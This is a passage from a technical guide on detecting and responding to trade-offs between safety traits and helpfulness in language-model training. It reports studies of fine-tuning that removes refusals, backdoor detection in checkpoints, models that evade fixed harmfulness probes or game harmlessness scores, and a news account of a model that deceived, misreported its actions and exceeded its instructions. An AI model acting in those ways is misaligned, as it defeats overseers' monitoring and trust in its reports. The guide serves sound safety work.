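Two traits can also separate because the training path curves in a direction that harms one of them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that starts at its best for some safety skill, so a small move in any direction barely reduces that skill. In a toy model, honesty is s = −y², helpfulness is h = x + xy, and training starts at (0, 0) and optimises only helpfulness. At first, helpfulness rises fastest along x, which does not affect honesty. But as x grows, helpfulness also starts to rise with y, so training increases y and honesty falls. After training for a time t, y is about t²/2 and honesty has fallen by about t⁴/4, so doubling the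 training time makes the drop about 16 times as large. The cosine between the gradients of honesty and helpfulness is close to zero at first and reaches −0.42 by t = 0.5.

Springer and colleagues prove that if the same kind of bending occurs, the loss grows at least this fast early in training. A cosine measured early in training would then be falsely reassuring. The proof does not show how often real models meet these conditions.

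In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the role of conflict by varying how they chose the training data. Fine-tuning safe models on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%. The damage was comparable whether the examples were selected for high conflict, selected for low conflict or not selected, so strongly conflicting examples weren't necessary to cause it.

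They also found that the models could still detect harmful requests internally, but their last layers no longer turned this into a refusal. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without any training, and a few safety examples restored refusals. A developer can try the refusal phrase before running a branch. If it brings refusals back, the model can probably still detect harmful requests but no longer refuses them on its own.

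Bhandari and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of added parameters equal to about 1% of the model's own, and kept the model's own parameters fixed. They used one model and one random seed, and took only five to eight gradient readings per run. Full training of a larger model could give different results. Their scores also come from the ends of stages, so they don't show when in stage 2 the score for each objective began to fall.

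### Conflict inside the reward model

If the developer trained one reward model on both traits, that model may be the source of the conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, using six small architectures and three random seeds for each of three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness or both). Of the test items that at least one of the single-objective models got right, the joint model also got right 56.7% on helpfulness tasks and 62.3% on harmlessness tasks.

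These figures sound worse than they are. If the joint model's correct answers were unrelated to those of the other two, it would retain a share equal to its own accuracy, which was 50.5% and 61.0%. The single-objective models also had an easier job on refusals. On XSTest, which contains requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them, their accuracy was:

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
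|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness model almost always favoured refusals, and the helpfulness model favoured answers. At least one of them was right on nearly every item, but neither distinguished requests that should be refused from requests that should be answered. The joint model scored lower than the harmlessness model on the first kind and lower than the helpfulness model on the second, but much higher than either overall.

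Evidence from inside the models is more useful for finding a cause. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the most active 10% of neurons in each single-objective model. About half of these neurons were shared between the two objectives, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the joint model lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered scores by at most 1.2.

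They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the joint model and checked whether the two copies moved the joint model's accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so almost all the evidence for opposite effects comes from the harmlessness tasks.

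The study's reward models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards. The study didn't train any language model against them, so it can't show that a conflict in the reward model causes a break during training. A developer could test that with a branch of the training run that replaces the joint reward model with two separate ones.

### Reading the training data from a checkpoint

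A training log may be incomplete, especially if a contractor or customer supplied the data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, looked for signs of harmful training data in the parameters themselves, without running the model. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune reference copies of the base model on purely harmful answers, purely refusals, or ordinary useful data.
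2. Subtract the base model's parameters from each copy, and average the differences for each kind of data.
3. Subtract the base model's parameters from the unknown checkpoint, and fit the result as a mixture of the harmful average and the non-harmful ones.
4. Divide the harmful weight by the sum of the weights to get a score between 0 and 1.

The score was tested on 760 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that was between 0% and 100% harmful. Within each model, its rank correlation with the harmful share of the data was 0.986 to 0.992. The score ranks checkpoints by harmful share but doesn't estimate the percentage.

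In a control experiment, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical harmful requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score rose with the share of harmful requests only for the compliant models, so it reflects the answers the models were trained to give and not just the subject of the requests. Across another 300 checkpoints from several stages of training, higher scores also went with more successful attacks, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.93.

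The method needs reference checkpoints from the same base model, about four to eight for each kind of data. It also recognises only the kinds of harm that the references cover. Without references for backdoors, where a secret phrase triggers toxic answers, it scored 0.23 at separating affected checkpoints from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. Adding backdoor references raised the score to 0.72. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so developers can't yet rely on the method when traits separate during reinforcement learning.

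## Responding to a confirmed trade-off

Once the developer knows the likely cause of a trade-off, they have to decide whether to accept it and, if not, what to change. The easiest responses reuse existing models, while changing the objective or the data requires training again. The developer can also withhold the model from release.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The simplest response is to keep a checkpoint from before the losses became too large. The developer should write down the selection rule before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to prefer almost any checkpoint.

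*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study of training models to be more honest or less harmful, used a rule of this kind. For honesty, it took the checkpoint with the highest honesty score among those that kept at least 95% of the base model's utility. Utility was the average of three scores (knowledge, mathematics and instruction following), each relative to the base model's. Here is the rule applied to an invented run:

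| Checkpoint | Honesty | Utility (% of base) | Keeps 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 101 | yes |
| 2 | 66 | 99 | yes |
| 3 | 70 | 97 | yes |
| 4 | 73 | 95.4 | yes |
| 5 | 72 | 96 | yes |
| 6 | 78 | 91 | no |

Checkpoint 6 is the most honest but has lost too much utility, so the developer keeps checkpoint 4.

Checkpoint 4's honesty score of 73% is probably too high, because the developer chose the checkpoint for its high score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally honest, each with a true score of 70%, and the developer tests them all on the same 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the checkpoints' results on individual questions correlate at 0.7, much of that error is shared by all of them, but the rest still has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 of these standard deviations, or nearly 5 points, above the true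 value. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes this bias. If checkpoint 4 then scores 70%, that is the score to report.

The utility limit has the same weakness. If a checkpoint's true utility is 94% and the standard error is 1 point, it passes a 95% limit 16% of the time. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the limit. With a standard error of 1 point and a one-sided 95% interval, checkpoints 4 and 5 fail this rule, so the developer keeps checkpoint 3.

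A limit on average utility also allows larger losses in individual abilities. In the same study, the selected DPO version of Mistral 7B kept about 96% of its utility on average, but only 92% of its score on school mathematics problems.

### Mixing the weights from before and after

If no single checkpoint balances the traits well enough, the developer can average the parameters of two models, as Lin and colleagues did to reduce the alignment tax. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) applies the same method to calibration, which gets much worse during post-training.

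Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The tester sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 0.3. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, seven base models had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07, while their post-trained versions had an ECE between 0.33 and 0.66. The post-trained versions were about as accurate as the base models but far more confident.

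Hu and colleagues then mixed the two versions of each model, where λ is the weight on the post-trained one. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Instruction following | Safety on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
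| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the mixture is more accurate than either parent. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mixture is also better calibrated than the post-trained parent, but much worse calibrated than the base model. The paper describes such mixtures as dominating their parents. This is true for the post-trained parent on accuracy and calibration, but not once instruction following is included.

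The safety scores in the last column are the main problem. Moving a tenth of the way back towards the base model barely reduces instruction following and improves ECE by 0.10, but it lowers the safety score by 28 points. A developer who tuned λ only on accuracy and calibration would not notice the drop. Hu and colleagues respond that a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That does little to help a developer who wants to release the safer model, and their own data don't quite support the claim. Every mixture of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on the same safety test, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

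If the model has lost only calibration, temperature scaling is a safer option. It rescales the model's stated confidence with a single number fitted to labelled examples. It can't make answers more accurate, and each task needs its own labelled examples. But if the developer applies it only to the reported confidence, it doesn't change the answers or the safety training.

These experiments mixed finished models from the two ends of post-training. A developer with a trade-off would more naturally mix the last checkpoint before the break with the latest one. That mixture may behave better because the two checkpoints are closer together, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Choosing the best of nine values of λ also means selecting from noisy results, so the chosen mixture needs the same retest as a chosen checkpoint.

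Mixing models also seems to be a poor substitute for training on both goals. When Li and colleagues mixed a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for harmlessness, every mix gave a worse balance between the two than joint training did.

### Holding one trait above a floor

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can pay for any loss of honesty. Constrained training instead maximises helpfulness on the condition that honesty stays above a floor. The usual method adds a variable weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains on

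helpfulness + μ × (honesty − floor)

After each round, the developer's software updates the weight:

new μ = max(0, μ + step × (floor − honesty))

With a floor of 80 and a step of 0.05, an honesty score of 76 raises μ by 0.2, so the next round puts more weight on honesty. A score of 82 lowers μ by 0.1. When honesty is well above the floor, μ falls to zero and training concentrates on helpfulness. At an exact solution, raising the floor by one point would lower helpfulness by about μ points.

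A floor keeps a trait from falling below a set level but doesn't push it higher. Li and colleagues tested Safe RLHF, which uses such a floor, on a model that already nearly met its harmlessness constraint. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness hardly changed. They suspect that the weight on harmlessness dropped too quickly for the model to become more harmless. Holding harmlessness steady is enough for a developer who only wants to stop a decline, but if the trait is already too weak, the floor has to be higher than its current level.

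The honesty score in the formula normally comes from a reward model, so training can exploit it like any other proxy. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how far a developer can safely push several rewards at once. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic metrics in place of human ratings.

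In one study with two rewards, training on either reward alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The study calls the reward value at the peak the proxy point. It then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and the surface's highest point was not at the two separate proxy points. The rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. Limits based on the joint peak worked better than limits found one reward at a time. A developer who adds a third reward therefore can't assume the old limits on the first two are still safe.

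Their best method held each reward at its limit and otherwise kept the model as close as possible to its starting point. It ended with a higher evaluation score over five runs than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it was more stable when they trained three times as long. But setting the limits 10% too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation.

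Moskovitz and colleagues used the evaluation score both to find the limits and to judge the results, and they acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. A developer who copies this approach needs a separate evaluation for the final check. The mathematics also guarantees only that the average over training converges, so honesty may swing above and below the floor. The checkpoint the developer keeps has to meet the floor itself.

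*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that such constraints, like the usual drift penalty, keep the model near its starting point whether or not the reward model is reliable further away. Its method instead penalises words that the reward model's training data would not contain at that point in an answer. In the paper's tests, the reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9% of the time when the answers contained no such words, and 58.1% of the time otherwise (guessing would give 50%). The method directly addresses an unreliable reward model, so it wouldn't help if the reward model were accurate and the two traits really conflicted.

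### Rebalancing the gradients

A developer can also keep the same objectives and change how each update combines their gradients. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches for an update that improves every objective, as in Désidéri's result. It chooses weights for the gradients that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible.

MGDA gives the most weight to whichever objective has the shortest gradient. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 3, the honesty gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles. MGDA gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and both traits then improve at the same rate. This is wasteful if honesty is nearly as good as it can get and helpfulness could still improve a lot.

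Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), the method by Li and colleagues, first divides each gradient by its length. In the example, the weights become equal, and helpfulness improves three times as fast as honesty while both still improve. They compared GAPO with several alternatives on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Safe RLHF (a floor on harmlessness) | 5.02 | 1.83 |
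| Fast RL (adjusts the reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO scored best on both goals, but the scores come from the reward models used in training. GPT-4o also compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harm, and GAPO again did better than Safe RLHF. A version of GAPO that lets the developer choose the weights beat a plain weighted sum when the weights were fairly even, but was slightly worse when one goal got 80% of the weight. These results all come from one model. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the weights from only the last layer's gradients, so the guarantee that both goals improve no longer strictly holds.

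Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA), by He and Maghsudi, works with advantages instead of comparing gradients. An advantage measures how much better a choice of word turned out than expected. PAMA treats negative advantages as zero and weights the objectives so that the combined advantage is as small as possible. If a choice has advantages of 0.8 for one objective and 0.3 for the other, the combined advantage is 0.3. If they are 0.8 and −0.5, it is zero. At the level of a single choice, PAMA therefore reinforces only what is better than expected on every objective. This takes almost no extra computation, and He and Maghsudi trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

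The PAMA experiments trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, a larger GPT-2 to be long and funny, and LLaMA-2 7B to be long and harmless. In all three, PAMA balanced the two rewards better than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA. With the larger GPT-2, the weighted sum made the answers longer but hardly funnier, and MGDA made both scores worse. But length was one of the two goals every time, and flawed reward models tend to favour longer answers. The models were also again scored on the same rewards they were trained to maximise. The evidence that PAMA would help with honesty and helpfulness is therefore weaker than the evidence for GAPO.

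Neither method can resolve a conflict on the Pareto front. They may also do little when traits get worse although their gradients look unrelated, as happened in the study by Bhandari and colleagues. When bad data causes clearly opposed gradients, removing the opposing part of the gradient can work, as it did in SafeGrad, but removing the bad data would also work.

### Changing the data, or withholding the model

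If a branch showed that new data caused the loss, the obvious remedy is to return to the checkpoint before the break and continue with a different data mix. This option requires the most extra training, because the developer has to repeat everything after that checkpoint. The new run can also break somewhere else, so the developer should monitor it as closely as the old one.

If nothing works in time, the developer has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

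Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, relays further details from the Wall Street Journal. The model did not always accurately report what it had done, and Jain said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. The week before, OpenAI had also said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

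The two news reports are not enough to establish a trade-off between ability and honesty, even though OpenAI had called the Astra model state of the art in software engineering, science and other work. They give no scores, and they compare two finished models rather than checkpoints of one run. The deception might have appeared in the last stage of training or been present for months, and it might be unrelated to the gains in ability.

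The case is still a useful example of a release decision. Doing worse than the previous model on a safety evaluation counted against release, however good the model was at other things. By contrast, OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 despite some testers' doubts.

### Keeping an evaluation in reserve

A developer can no longer rely on an honesty test after training on it, or on a reward that resembles it. Such training is the natural reaction when the test reveals a problem, and it will raise the score. But the score is then a proxy, subject to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

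*Alignment via Training Against Probes* trained models to avoid setting off probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect a property such as harmfulness. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the models' activity shifted until the probes classed it as harmless, but the answers stayed harmful. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. They could tell the difference only because they also scored the models' answers.

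Even the successful models improved in an odd way. When asked how to make a bomb, one treated "bomb" as slang for "delicious" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer scores well for harmlessness but isn't a refusal, and a developer who tracked only the harmlessness score might assume it was.

A test can lose its independence without any training on it. Each time the developer uses it to pick a checkpoint, a value of λ or a floor, the choice favours whatever happened to score well on those questions. It therefore helps to have three separate sets of questions:

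- a training set, which can supply rewards and examples
- a working set, for monitoring the run and choosing between options
- a reserve set, for checking the final choice

The reserve question set should differ from the working set in more than wording, ideally by using different sources and a different judge. Otherwise both will miss the same problems. All rewordings of a question should go in the same set. Someone outside the training team should hold the reserve set and report only a pass or a fail, because a team that sees detailed results may be tempted to fix the model's answers to individual questions.

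If the model fails on the reserve set and the developer changes something in response, those questions have influenced the model and should move to the working set. The developer can plan for this by splitting the reserve into batches, one for each attempt. In the earlier example, detecting a 3-point change took 838 paired questions, so three attempts would need about 2,500. Much smaller sets are common. The probe study checked its selected harmlessness models on 40 new prompts, and with that many prompts a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points.

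### Who decides, and what to write down

Statistics can show that the model loses half a point of honesty for each point of helpfulness it gains, but whether that exchange is good depends on who uses the model and what happens when it is wrong. The decision should therefore rest with the people accountable for the release rather than the team running the evaluations. The accountable people should also set the limits on acceptable losses, and at least one of them should have the power to block a release and no stake in the release date.

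Converting benchmark points into numbers of events gives a better basis for this decision, because one point on one test may matter far more than one point on another. Suppose the test questions resemble real use, the model answers a million factual questions a day, and a new checkpoint gives useful answers 4 percentage points more often but false answers 2 percentage points more often. That is 40,000 more useful answers and 20,000 more false ones every day. The new checkpoint is worth adopting only if a false answer does less than twice as much harm as a useful one does good. This is probably true for film recommendations but almost certainly not for questions about drug doses, where the decision-makers may want to set a fixed minimum for accuracy rather than trade it against helpfulness.

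Whatever they choose, the record should let someone else check the decision later. It needs:

- the alarm, the scores behind it and the suspected cause
- the limits and the selection rule, with the date when the developer fixed them
- every option tried, including the failures, because the bias in the winner's score depends on how many there were
- the settings of the chosen response, such as λ, the floor or the new data mix
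- each use of the reserve set and its result
- the exchange rate accepted, who accepted it and why

The developer should also keep the checkpoints from before and after the trade-off began. If a trade-off appears in the next model, comparing that model with these checkpoints will be the quickest way to find out whether the problem is the same.
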